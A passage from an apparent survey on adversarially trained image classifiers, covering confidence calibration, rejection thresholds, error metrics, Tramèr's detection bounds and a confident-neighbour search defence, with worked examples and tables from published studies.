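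Softer training targets can still help. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), smoothed labels and distillation, which trains a network partly on another network's output probabilities, can reduce robust overfitting and raise peak robustness, though there is no unified explanation of why. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that equal smoothing for all images is inadequate for hard examples, and proposes more smoothing for harder images. It also found that removing the hard images altogether was not the best solution.

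### Ranking is different from calibration

A defender who rejects answers below a confidence threshold needs right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones, but the confidence does not have to be calibrated. The usual measure of this separation is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value near 0 means that wrong answers usually have higher confidence than right ones.

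Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate and gives every answer with a confidence of 0.85. Its ECE is zero, but its AUC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose another, equally accurate classifier gives right answers a confidence of 0.40 and wrong answers 0.30. Its ECE is very poor, at 0.555, but its AUC is 1, and a threshold of 0.35 would reject all its wrong answers and no right ones.

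Temperature scaling can repair the calibration of the second classifier but does not fix the first. It never changes which of two predictions is more confident when there are only two classes, but it can when there are more. Suppose there are ten classes. In one image, the top logit is 0.5 above its nearest rival and the other eight are far below. In another, the top logit is 2.5 above nine equal rivals. At a temperature of 1, the confidences are 0.62 for the first image and 0.58 for the second. At 0.5, they are 0.73 and 0.94, which reverses the order. A defender should therefore set the temperature before choosing a confidence threshold.

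Grabinski and colleagues give AUCs for six CIFAR-10 networks of two architectures.

| Network | Clean | PGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| PreActResNet-18, adversarially trained | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| PreActResNet-18, adversarially trained, with changed downsampling | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
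| WideResNet-28-10, adversarially trained, with learned activation functions | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

On clean images, confidence separates correct answers from errors slightly less well in the robust networks than in the ordinary ones. Under PGD attacks, it works far better in the robust networks, which give the correct answer higher confidence in more than 95% of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Rejecting the ordinary networks' least confident answers under these attacks would mostly remove correct ones.

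The changed downsampling applies to the layers that shrink a network's internal image. Shrinking can turn fine patterns into false coarse ones, an error called aliasing. Frequency low cut pooling removes the fine patterns first. In ten training runs, networks with this layer were highly confident in right answers and less confident in wrong ones. The learned activation functions replace the ReLU, a fixed function that sets negative values to zero. Earlier work had linked the ReLU to high confidence regardless of correctness. Both changes are associated with slightly higher AUCs. However, the evidence for activation functions is limited because only one model on the leaderboard used anything other than a ReLU. The networks in the table also came from different research groups with different training methods, so the layers may not explain the whole difference.

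Grabinski and colleagues nevertheless concluded that robust models are about as weak as ordinary ones against unseen adversaries, by which they meant the Square attack. Averaged over all their CIFAR models, confidence identified errors under Square about equally well in both kinds, and the ordinary models were at least as accurate. They inferred that adversarial training overfits to gradient-based attacks. Their ImageNet results give reason to doubt this, because the robust networks clearly did better under Square too. The attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76% to 11%, but that of a robust one only from 64% to 57%. The version of Square used on the CIFAR models may have been too weak to show the difference. Also, although Square is a new attack method, its perturbations stay within a limited budget, so it doesn't test changes outside the threat model, such as a larger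 radius or another norm.

The high AUCs under attack are probably too optimistic as well. The Square attack stops near the decision boundary, where confidence is low. PGD lowers the true-class probability but isn't designed to concentrate the rest on one wrong class. Wu and colleagues found many confident errors on an adversarially trained network when they targeted each wrong class in turn.

On inputs that no attacker has altered, the results are mixed. On images with common corruptions, confidence was a better indicator of errors on average in robust networks than in non-robust ones, but a worse one when the corruption was fog or a change in brightness, contrast or saturation. *RobustBench* found that ℓ∞ adversarial training generally made confidence less effective at separating CIFAR-10 images from images of other datasets, such as photographs of textures or house numbers.

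Results from conformal prediction are more favourable. A conformal predictor returns a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, so the sets grow when the network's scores separate the classes poorly. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested these sets at different attack strengths and found them substantially smaller and more stable after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

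### Larger images and vision-language models

The evidence for ImageNet is less consistent. Grabinski and colleagues tested only five robust ImageNet models, all ResNets or a wide variant. These were less overconfident than ordinary models and had a lower calibration error. On clean images, the ordinary model's confidence flagged errors best. Under both attacks, the largest robust model did best and the smallest did worse than the others. This may mean that larger networks are better at separating right from wrong answers.

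*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a study of newer models, did not confirm the calibration benefit. It evaluated 326 ImageNet models, including 11 pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained models, some of them transformers and modern convolutional networks. Calibration error rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068 with adversarial training, though the evidence for an increase was weak (p below 0.2). These values are not comparable with those above because the study combines the ECE with a related measure. Average accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. Across all 326 models, adversarial robustness and calibration were not significantly correlated. Lower overconfidence therefore doesn't imply better calibration, at least on clean ImageNet images.

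In an extreme form of the problem, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, can be more certain about attacked pictures than about clean ones. It classifies a picture by comparing it with descriptions such as "This is a photo of a dog", so it can handle classes for which it had no labelled training images. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, attacked it on 16 datasets with changes of at most 1/255. AutoAttack reduced its average accuracy from 64.5% to 0.5%. On most datasets, the attacks also lowered the entropy of its output, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one class gets all the probability.

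Lu and colleagues then retrained CLIP's image encoder on attacked images, with a penalty for differences between the clean and attacked outputs. The penalty also covers the overall size of the scores, which the softmax discards. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 30.6%, while clean accuracy fell to 54.2%. Training on attacked images without the penalty gave 28.7% under attack and 43.8% on clean images, and a penalty on the softmax probabilities alone gave at most 29.1% under attack. At a radius of 2/255, they also report a lower ECE under AutoAttack than for earlier adversarially trained versions of CLIP, and uncertainty estimates that detect errors better. As with smaller classifiers, the retrained model was less certain than the original on clean images. The attacks in these tests were designed to change the predicted label, not to make the wrong answer look certain.

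## Rejecting inputs of low confidence

Under attack, adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The simplest way to use this is to decline to answer when confidence is low. Wu and colleagues proposed the following rule, in which F(x) with the subscript i is the probability that the network gives to class i:

$$\text{output}(x)=\begin{cases}\arg\max_i F(x)_i & \text{if } \max_i F(x)_i\ge p_0\\ \bot & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

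The symbol ⊥ means that the classifier declines to answer, and p₀ is the threshold. With p₀ = 0.9, the classifier answers "cat" if it gives that label a probability of 0.93. At 0.85 it declines, and the picture might go to a person instead. The rule works with any trained network and adds almost no computation. But some clean pictures fall below the threshold, so the rule helps only if it stops enough attacks to make up for the clean pictures it rejects.

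### Setting the threshold

A defender doesn't know in advance which attack will come, so it makes sense to choose the threshold from clean pictures alone. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, set aside 1,000 clean test pictures and chose the threshold that at least 99% of the correctly classified ones would pass. This is a true positive rate of 99%, where a "positive" is a clean picture that the network classifies correctly. They also tried rates of 98% and 95%. Because no attacked picture affects the choice, one can compare different networks at the same rate of rejecting correctly classified clean pictures.

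On CIFAR-10, a true positive rate of 99% gave a confidence threshold of 0.59 for an ordinary network, but only 0.29 for an adversarially trained network from Mądry's group and 0.30 for a TRADES network. The thresholds are lower because robust networks are underconfident. Some of their correct answers on clean images have a confidence of only about 0.3, and a defender who wants to keep nearly all correct answers has to accept these too. But a threshold of 0.29 is easy to pass. Even an attacked image on the boundary between two classes, with a probability of almost one half for each, would get through.

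Wu and colleagues instead fixed the threshold at 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99 and reported how many correctly classified clean pictures were left. These thresholds stop more attacks but also reject between 10% and 27% of the clean pictures.

### Counting failures

A classifier that can decline has more possible outcomes than one that always answers, and researchers count them in different ways. Suppose a network with a threshold receives 100 test images, with these invented results:

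| Result on the clean image | Images | Images where an attacker can get a wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 78 | 14 |
| Right but rejected | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong, accepted or not | 13 | 11 |

Wu and colleagues use the adversarially wrong prediction ratio. It covers only the images that the network classifies correctly before any rejection, and is the share of those on which an attack produces a wrong answer that is not rejected. In the example, this is 20 out of 87, or 23%. They separately report the share of clean images kept, which is 78 out of 87, or 90%.

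Stutz and colleagues use the confidence-thresholded robust error, which covers all images. For a threshold τ, it is

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\text{images with a permitted version that is wrong and has confidence}\ge\tau}{\text{images with a permitted version that has confidence}\ge\tau}$$

where the permitted versions include the clean image. The numerator in the example is 14 + 6 + 11 = 31. If no version of the remaining 3 rejected images and 2 misclassified images ever passes the threshold, the denominator is 95 and the error is 33%. With a threshold of zero, this is the ordinary robust error. Rejecting a clean image does not count as a failure, so a high threshold can make the error look small. For this reason, the figure means little unless one also knows the true positive rate.

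Robust error with detection does count clean rejections. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}\{f(x)\ne y\ \text{ or }\ f(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

where f is the classifier with its rejection rule and d(x, x̂) is the distance between the clean picture x and the altered picture x̂. The classifier succeeds on an image only if it answers correctly on the clean version and either answers correctly or declines on every altered version. It fails on 14 + 9 + 13 = 36 images in the example, or 36%. A classifier that rejected everything would have an error of 100%.

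The same network thus has a failure rate of 23%, 33% or 36%, depending on the measure. Many papers on detecting attacks instead report only the AUC for distinguishing correctly classified clean images from successful attacks. Its weaknesses are that it averages over all thresholds, including those that would reject half of the clean images, and that it ignores how many attacks succeed in the first place.

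Results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, show that the AUC can be misleading. Stutz and colleagues compared a network with standard adversarial training to one trained to be unsure on attacked images. The standard network had the higher AUC, 0.73 against 0.70. But at a true positive rate of 99%, rejecting inputs below the confidence threshold reduced its robust error only from 48.4% to 47.5%, while it reduced the other network's from 97.8% to 38.5%. Tramèr likewise found that a single AUC gives no useful bound on robust error with detection. For papers that report error rates at a fixed threshold, he adds the share of clean images rejected, the share of attacks missed and the clean error. The sum is an upper bound on the robust error with detection, because the same image can count more than once.

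### The 2018 rejection experiment

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified correctly. They targeted the confidence threshold directly by using the stronger PGD search mentioned earlier, with 100 steps from each random start, to maximize the probability of each wrong label. They then kept the most confident wrong answer for each image.

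The last column below is calculated from the other columns and is not in their paper. It gives the share of the 1,000 images on which the classifier fails in Tramèr's sense.

| Radius | Threshold | Wrong without rejection | Wrong and accepted | Clean images kept | Combined failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.90 | 11% | 2.2% | 86.7% | 13.3–15.5% |
| 0.010 | 0.95 | 11% | 1.1% | 82.5% | 17.5–18.6% |
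| 0.010 | 0.99 | 11% | 0.0% | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| 0.015 | 0.90 | 14% | 5.4% | 89.6% | 10.4–15.8% |
| 0.015 | 0.95 | 14% | 2.9% | 85.6% | 14.4–17.3% |
| 0.015 | 0.99 | 14% | 0.3% | 75.9% | 24.1–24.4% |
| 0.020 | 0.90 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 90.0% | 14.7–24.7% |
| 0.020 | 0.95 | 21.7% | 9.0% | 85.7% | 14.3–23.3% |
| 0.020 | 0.99 | 21.7% | 3.8% | 75.4% | 24.6–28.4% |
| 0.030 | 0.90 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 90.0% | 29.7–39.7% |
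| 0.030 | 0.95 | 34.7% | 26.8% | 86.0% | 26.8–40.8% |
| 0.030 | 0.99 | 34.7% | 16.0% | 76.5% | 23.5–39.5% |

Low confidence is a good warning sign of an attack at small radii. Rejecting inputs with confidence below 0.95 stops 90% of the successful attacks at radius 0.010 and 79% at 0.015, but only 59% at 0.020 and 23% at 0.030, which is close to the radius used in training.

The same rule gave an ordinarily trained network almost no protection. Without rejection, the attack at radius 0.010 succeeded on 99.3% of images. With a threshold of 0.99, it still succeeded on 98.9%, and the threshold also rejected 7.4% of the clean images. The useful signal therefore comes from adversarial training.

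The absolute numbers are less certain. If the network classifies 87.3% of clean images correctly and the attack succeeds on 34.7% of those, accuracy under attack is 57%. Mądry and colleagues had measured 45.8% using an attack with a single start and 20 steps. Their radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, was slightly larger, but this can hardly explain a gap of 11 points. The search in the rejection experiment probably missed many errors. It is hard to tell how many would have passed a confidence threshold, because the attack Mądry and colleagues used did not try to make the network's wrong answers confident.

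The share of clean images kept at a given threshold should also be the same at every radius, because clean images are not attacked. At a threshold of 0.90 it varies from 86.7% to 90.0%, presumably because Wu and colleagues drew a new sample for each radius. Differences of one or two percentage points between rows therefore mean little.

### The cost of clean rejections

At radius 0.010 and threshold 0.90, the attacker can still get a wrong answer accepted on 2.2% of the images, and the rule rejects 13.3% of the clean ones. The paper does not report how many images are in both groups, so the combined failure rate could be anywhere from 13.3%, if all of the 2.2% are also among the rejected clean images, to 15.5%, if none are. The whole range is above the 11% failure rate without rejection. If a rejection is as bad as a wrong answer, the defender would do better to accept everything.

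At radius 0.020 and threshold 0.95, the combined failure is between 14.3% and 23.3%, compared with 21.7% without rejection, so we can't tell from the published numbers whether rejection helps. Rejection makes things worse in six of the table's twelve rows, though by less than half a percentage point in one of them, and we can't tell whether it helps in the other six.

The true values probably lie towards the lower end of each range. A clean image with low confidence is usually close to a decision boundary, which also makes it easier to attack, so the two groups should overlap a good deal. If they overlapped completely at radius 0.030 and threshold 0.99, the rule would cut failures from 34.7% to 23.5%. The largest possible gain is at this radius, even though confidence is the weakest signal there, because there are many more successful attacks to stop.

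Whether rejection is worthwhile also depends on what a rejection costs. A doctor who has to look at an extra scan loses a few minutes, while a wrong diagnosis may cost far more. Suppose a rejection costs c times as much as a wrong answer, and attackers alter a share a of all inputs. At radius 0.010 and threshold 0.90, the rule prevents 8.8 wrong answers for every 100 attacked images and rejects 13.3 of every 100 clean ones. Ignoring any further rejections that the attacks themselves cause, the rule pays off if

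$$13.3\,c<8.8\,a,\quad\text{or}\quad c<0.66\,a$$

If every input is under attack, a high threshold is worthwhile only if a rejection does less than two thirds as much harm as a wrong answer, and if one input in ten is, the limit falls to about 7%. A defender who expects few attacks should therefore set a high threshold only if rejections do very little harm. The calculation assumes that attackers want wrong answers, but some may instead want to force the classifier to reject inputs.

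A threshold also catches some ordinary mistakes, which helps a defender even if nobody attacks. The experiment leaves out this benefit because its sample contains only images that the network classifies correctly. In the experiments of Stutz and colleagues, a threshold with a true positive rate of 99% lowered the error on accepted clean images from 13.0% to 11.7% for the network from Mądry's group, and from 15.2% to 13.2% for the TRADES network.

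### A threshold that keeps nearly all clean answers

The cautious thresholds of Stutz and colleagues reject few clean inputs but also give little protection. They attacked each CIFAR-10 image with up to seven methods, most of which maximized the probability of a wrong class, and kept the most confident result. At radius 0.03 and a true positive rate of 99%, the threshold changed the robust error as follows.

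| Network | Without rejection | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarially trained, from Mądry's group | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| TRADES | 43.5% | 41.9% |
| Adversarially trained by Stutz and colleagues | 59.9% | 59.5% |

Lowering the true positive rate to 95% reduced the error of the network from Mądry's group by only about one more point. Stutz and colleagues concluded that such small gains do not justify rejecting more clean inputs.

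Outside the threat model used in training, the threshold had practically no effect. At radius 0.06, twice the training radius, it reduced the same network's error from 84.5% to 84.3%. With ℓ2 changes of size 2, the error stayed at 98.7%. When an attack started from random noise and raised the network's confidence within a radius of 0.03, 78.5% of the resulting images passed the threshold. This is consistent with the theory, since separation applies only near real data.

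These results do not contradict those of Wu and colleagues. At radius 0.03, a threshold of 0.90 removed only about one in seven successful attacks, even though it rejected a tenth of the clean images. A much lower threshold would remove fewer attacks.

### Why the signal fades near the training radius

Wu and colleagues suspected two possible causes of this loss of signal, a poor PGD search during training and a neighbourhood too large for any network. In support of the second, they argued that a neighbourhood of radius 0.03 includes pictures that are almost random noise. This seems exaggerated, since a photograph remains easy to recognise after changes of that size. They proposed training networks to give confident correct answers only within a smaller radius, such as 0.01, and to be unsure beyond it.

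Some evidence suggests that a poor search is not to blame. Stutz and colleagues trained networks with 40 PGD steps per image instead of the seven used by Mądry and colleagues, and their threshold still rejected few attacks. They also trained a network on the attack that maximizes the probability of a wrong class. Against that same attack, the threshold lowered the network's robust error only from 61.7% to 61.5%. But this evidence is limited, because their thresholds were so low that they would have rejected few attacks on any network with moderately confident errors.

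A simpler explanation, which may be enough, is that a larger radius leaves the attacker more room to raise the model's confidence after the label changes. Suppose an image has to move by 0.009 before its label changes. At radius 0.010, the attacker has only 0.001 left to raise confidence in the wrong answer, while at radius 0.030 the attacker has 0.021 left. A fixed threshold would therefore stop a smaller share of attacks as the radius grew, even if confidence rose at the same rate beyond every decision boundary.

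### How much rejection could achieve

Tramèr proved that letting a classifier reject inputs can at most double the radius at which it is robust, if computation is unlimited. Any classifier with a rejection rule and a robust error with detection of β at radius ε can be converted into one that always answers and has a robust error of at most β at radius ε/2. The new classifier gives the original's answer for any input the original accepts. For a rejected input, it searches within ε/2 for an input that the original accepts, and gives the original's answer for that one.

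Suppose an attacked picture lies within ε/2 of a clean picture on which the original classifier succeeds. The search will find an accepted picture, because the clean picture is accepted and lies within the search radius of ε/2. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean one. Within that distance, the original classifier accepts only right answers, so the new classifier's answer must be right.

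Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. The reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than any known at the time, probably because most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks. The results of Wu and colleagues pass this check easily. At radius 0.020, the combined failure is at least 14.3%, which would imply a classifier with the same failure rate at 0.010. The network without rejection already has a lower failure rate of 11% at that radius.

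Tramèr also proved the converse, which suggests that a confidence threshold doesn't use all of the network's robustness. An ordinary classifier can be turned into a detector that rejects an image whenever another image within ε/2 gets a different label. If the classifier has a robust error of β at radius ε/2, the detector's robust error with detection at radius ε is at most β. If the attack results in the 2018 table are exact, this detector would fail on at most 11% of the images at radius 0.020 and 14% at radius 0.030, while the best confidence thresholds in the table fail on at least 14.3% and 23.5%. However, the detector needs a perfect search for images with a different label, and an attacker could exploit any image for which a real search missed one. These figures therefore show only that the network contains more information than its confidence reveals.

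### Other scores and newer training methods

A classifier that may decline to predict is also called a selective classifier. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes confidence, under the name softmax response, as the traditional baseline for deciding when to decline. The same network provides other scores, such as the entropy, the margin between the two largest probabilities, and the energy score, which depends on the overall size of the logits.

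Confidence, entropy and margin always rank pictures in the same order when there are two classes, but can rank them differently when there are more. Suppose a model with ten classes gives one picture a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes and zero for the rest. It gives another picture 0.55 for one class and 0.05 for each of the others. A rule based on confidence or margin would reject the first picture before the second. A rule based on entropy would reject the second before the first, because the entropy is 0.69 for the first and 1.68 for the second. An attack that stops just after the label changes often leaves a picture like the first one, so entropy may be a poor choice against such attacks.

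In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested seven adversarial training methods as selective classifiers, using entropy to decide which inputs to reject. They trained the networks on the same data, with the same architectures and training budget, and attacked them with AutoAttack. At each entropy threshold, they recorded the coverage, which is the share of inputs that the network answers, and the share of all inputs that it answers wrongly. The AUGRC is the average of this second share over all levels of coverage, and a lower value is better.

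The AUGRC mixes two things, because a network with fewer errors gets a better value even if its uncertainty is no more informative. If e is the error rate and the AUC is based on entropy instead of confidence, then

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=\frac{e^2}{2}+e(1-e)(1-\mathrm{AUC})$$

One can therefore calculate the AUC from the published accuracy and AUGRC. The table gives the resulting values for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, with a wide residual network and basic data augmentation.

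| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUGRC | Calculated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6% | 12.3% | 0.98 |
| TRADES | 52.9% | 12.8% | 0.93 |
| TRADES with perturbed weights | 55.9% | 11.3% | 0.94 |
| IKL-AT, which uses a modified divergence penalty | 56.2% | 11.3% | 0.93 |
| EV-AT, the method proposed in the paper | 55.4% | 10.7% | 0.97 |

Sournac and colleagues concluded that higher robust accuracy doesn't reliably make a network better at choosing which inputs to reject, and the calculated values support this. IKL-AT is almost five points more accurate under attack than standard adversarial training, but its entropy separates right from wrong answers less well. The three methods with the lowest AUC all penalize differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked inputs. EV-AT does too, but it also trains the network's uncertainty directly,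 and its AUC is close to that of standard training.

Their claim that uncertainty no longer separates right from wrong answers under attack is too strong for networks with an AUC above 0.9. But a network with a high AUC can still do poorly at a strict threshold. For networks trained with another form of data augmentation, Sournac and colleagues measured coverage, the share of attacked images a network could answer with at most 5% of its answers wrong. Coverage was 26% for TRADES with perturbed weights, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for another variant of TRADES. These networks classified about half of the attacked images correctly, so they could have answered between 53% and 58% if every right answer had ranked above every wrong one. An adaptive attack would probably reduce coverage further.

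## Correcting an answer by searching for a confident neighbour

Rejecting an attacked picture leaves the user without an answer. However, the original picture lies within the attacker's radius of the attacked one, and the network probably classifies the original correctly and with more confidence. Wu and colleagues therefore proposed a method called Highly Confident Near Neighbor (HCNN), which searches near every incoming picture for a version that the network classifies more confidently and answers with that version's label.

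### How the search works

For an incoming picture x, HCNN computes

$$\mathrm{HCNN}_\xi(x)=\arg\max_{z\in N(x,\xi)}\Big(\max_i F(z)_i-\lambda\,|z-x|\Big)$$

where ξ is the search radius and λ sets how much extra confidence justifies a longer move. Suppose the network has a confidence of 0.80 at a picture 0.002 away and 0.85 at a picture 0.010 away. With λ = 10 their scores are 0.78 and 0.75, so HCNN picks the nearer one.

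There are two simpler variants. The most confident neighbour sets λ to zero, so it ignores distance within the search radius and picks the farther picture in the example. The nearest confident neighbour takes the closest picture that reaches a fixed confidence level. That would be the nearer picture for a level of 0.75 and the farther one for 0.82. Wu and colleagues tested only the most confident neighbour.

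Finding such a neighbour is the same kind of problem as attacking the network, so the defender can use an attack to solve it. For each label, PGD starts from the incoming picture and raises that label's probability as far as it can within the search radius. On CIFAR-10 this produces ten candidates, and the defender keeps the one with the highest confidence. One of the ten runs targets the correct label, although the defender doesn't know which. Wu and colleagues used 500 steps per label, or 5,000 gradient steps per picture, and a network with a thousand classes would need 500,000.

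They suggested a shortcut that needs only one run. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, so a search for low entropy has the same ideal end point as a search for high confidence, and gradient descent can lower the entropy directly. But the shortcut is biased towards the answer the network already gives. Suppose a two-class network gives an attacked cat 0.6 for "truck" and 0.4 for "cat". Entropy is highest at an even split, so small steps that lower it make "truck" more probable. To reach "cat", the search would first have to raise the entropy. With more classes the answer can change during the search, but the leading class still has an advantage. The ten separate runs avoid this problem.

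### Room for the attacker and for the search

The attacker can move a picture by up to η and the search can move it by up to ξ more, so the picture that decides the answer may lie η + ξ from the clean one. Confidence is informative only within the radius δ around the data where the network makes few confident errors, a property called separation. Wu and colleagues therefore require η + ξ ≤ δ. They trained their network against attacks of radius 0.03, so a search of radius 0.015 leaves 0.015 for the attacker.

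Their Proposition 3 describes what a perfect search would achieve under this condition. Call a picture good if no wrong class reaches probability p anywhere within δ of it. Suppose that all but a fraction q of pictures are good, and that wherever the attacker moves a good picture, the correct label reaches p somewhere within the search radius. Then the classifier that answers with the most confident neighbour has (1 − p, q, η)-separation.

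For example, let p be 0.9 and suppose an attacker moves a good photograph of a cat by η. The whole search region lies within δ of the clean photograph, so no wrong class reaches 0.9 in it. By assumption, "cat" does reach 0.9 somewhere in the region. The most confident neighbour is therefore classified as a cat, and all the wrong classes together get at most 0.1 at that point. Without the search, a wrong class could have a probability of almost 0.9 near a good photograph. The search thus turns a limit on confident errors into correct answers, but only within a smaller radius.

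The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the correct label always reaches confidence p nearby. If the search radius is at least as large as the attack radius, the search region includes the clean picture, so the assumption holds whenever the network gives the correct label a confidence of at least p on clean pictures. Adversarially trained networks are often not that confident. In the rejection experiment, 10% to 13% of correctly classified clean pictures had a confidence below 0.9, and about a quarter had a confidence below 0.99. A more confident version may exist close to each of these pictures, but no theorem guarantees it.

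The same experiment shows that the proposition can guarantee little for this network. With η = ξ = 0.010, the relevant separation is at radius 0.020, where the attack found errors with a confidence of at least 0.9 around 14.7% of the correctly classified images. Without the search, the network fails on only 11% of such images at radius 0.010. With η = ξ = 0.015, the two figures are 29.7% and 14%. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the share of bad pictures to 3.8% in the first case and 16.0% in the second. The proposition could then guarantee an improvement at the smaller radius, but only if the correct label reached a confidence of 0.99 near every attacked version of the good pictures.

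### The test on 9,000 attacked inputs

In practice, the search might still do better than the proposition guarantees, because the correct label only has to reach a higher confidence than the wrong ones, not a fixed level. Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images that the network classified correctly and attacked each one nine times, once for every wrong label. Each attack used 1,000 PGD steps to maximise the confidence in the target wrong label. They then ran the search on all 9,000 attacked images, with a search radius equal to the attack radius.

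| | Radius 0.010 | Radius 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before the search | 352 | 469 |
| Wrong answers that the search corrected | 94 | 114 |
| Right answers that the search broke | 27 | 20 |
| Wrong answers after the search | 285 | 375 |
| Right label among the two most confident candidates | 99.4% | 98.9% |

The search removed about a fifth of the errors at both radii. The percentages in the last row are high largely because most of the 9,000 attacks had failed against the network alone, which gave the right answer on 96% of the inputs at the smaller radius and 95% at the larger. Among the inputs it got wrong, the right label was one of its top two in 302 of 352 cases at the smaller radius and 374 of 469 at the larger.

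In most of those cases the right label came second. The search found an image that the network confidently classified as a cat, but it also found one classified as a truck with even higher confidence. This is expected when the two radii are equal. The attacker has already moved the picture by η towards "truck", and the search can continue in the same direction until it is 2η from the clean photograph, where the network's confidence in "truck" may be higher still. Towards "cat", the search can only just get back to the clean photograph, where the network's confidence may be modest. A larger search radius would let the search go further towards both labels.

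At radius 0.015, the network also misclassified all ten candidates for 29 inputs. Each time, the clean photograph was within reach of the search and the network classified it correctly, so PGD probably failed to find a correct neighbour that existed.

These counts refer to attacked inputs, but an attacker succeeds on an image by producing any one of the nine wrong labels. In the rejection experiment, attacks of radius 0.010 succeeded on about 11% of images. If the same share holds here, the 352 errors came from roughly 110 images, or about three per image, and correcting one of the three would not protect the image. The 27 broken answers could also belong to images that were safe before. Wu and colleagues did not count images, so the search could have protected far fewer than 94 images, or even left more images vulnerable than before.

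### An attack that takes the search into account

All 9,000 attacks targeted only the network. An attacker who knows about the search would instead try to submit a picture that leads the search to a wrong label, regardless of how the network classifies the picture itself.

An attacker could look for the most confident truck within 2η of the clean cat and submit the picture halfway between the two. This midpoint is within η of the cat, so the threat model permits it, and the network may well classify it as a cat. The truck is also within η of the midpoint, so the search can reach the truck, and will return it unless it finds a cat with higher confidence. In the test, the search turned 27 and 20 right answers into wrong ones, even though the attacker wasn't trying to cause this. An attacker who was trying could use any confident error within twice the attack radius, and in the rejection experiment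 these were more common than errors of any confidence within the attack radius.

Wu and colleagues warned that the search might cause gradient masking, and they designed their attacks to raise confidence because the defence depends on it. These attacks are a more demanding test than ones that stop once the label changes, but they still optimize the network's output, not the search's. The measured drop in errors therefore shows what the search achieves against an attacker who doesn't expect it.

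Attacking the search directly is harder because the attacker would have to compute a gradient through thousands of steps. Attackers usually avoid this with the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence in full, computes the gradient at the picture it returns, and applies that gradient to the submitted picture as if the defence had changed nothing. Because the defence changes the picture only slightly, this gradient often points in a useful direction.

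### From detectors to classifiers and back

Tramèr's theorem on rejection uses almost the same construction to turn a detector that is robust at radius ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2. For each input the detector rejects, the classifier searches within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts. This is a search for a confident neighbour with η = ξ = ε/2, except that the neighbour must be accepted rather than confident.

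As in Proposition 3, the attacker and the search each use half of the radius within which the detector is reliable. But this theorem needs no separate assumption about clean pictures, because rejecting a clean picture already counts as an error by the detector.

The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes. If a code can detect any α errors in a message, its valid messages must lie more than α errors apart. A receiver can then correct up to α/2 errors by choosing the nearest valid message. Clean pictures correspond to valid messages, and the attacker's change corresponds to the errors.

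The converse uses a detector that rejects a picture whenever the classifier gives a different label to some other picture within ε/2. If this detector accepts an attacked cat as a truck at distance ε from the clean picture, the classifier must label every picture within ε/2 of the attacked one "truck", including the point halfway to the clean cat. This halfway point is also within ε/2 of the clean cat, so the classifier is not robust at distance ε/2 on the clean cat. The detector also rejects clean pictures within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so its accuracy on clean pictures is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2.

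Of 14 published detectors, 12 failed Tramèr's check, some by a wide margin. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy with detection of 75% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that radius, 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. For a handwritten-digit detector, the claimed figure was at least 74% at a radius of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit image to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore often replace a 1 with a genuine 7, which no defence should withstand. Later attacks broke many of the 14 detectors.

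The implied classifier needs unlimited computation, so it might not be surprising if it were very robust. Tramèr concedes that he can't rule this out, but he argues that data seem to limit current classifiers more than computation does. Adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but not on new ones, and his construction uses no additional data.

Certified defences come with a proof that no permitted change can alter the answer, so comparing them doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. A certified classifier with 39% robust accuracy at radius 4/255 implies an inefficient detector with 39% at 8/255, and an efficient certified detector reached 37% at that radius. For a classifier at 8/255 and a detector at 16/255, the figures are 33% and 32%. The agreement fits the idea that allowing rejection about doubles the radius at which a given robust accuracy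 is possible. Tramèr considers this weaker evidence than it appears, because with unlimited computation one could certify any robust classifier by checking every permitted picture.

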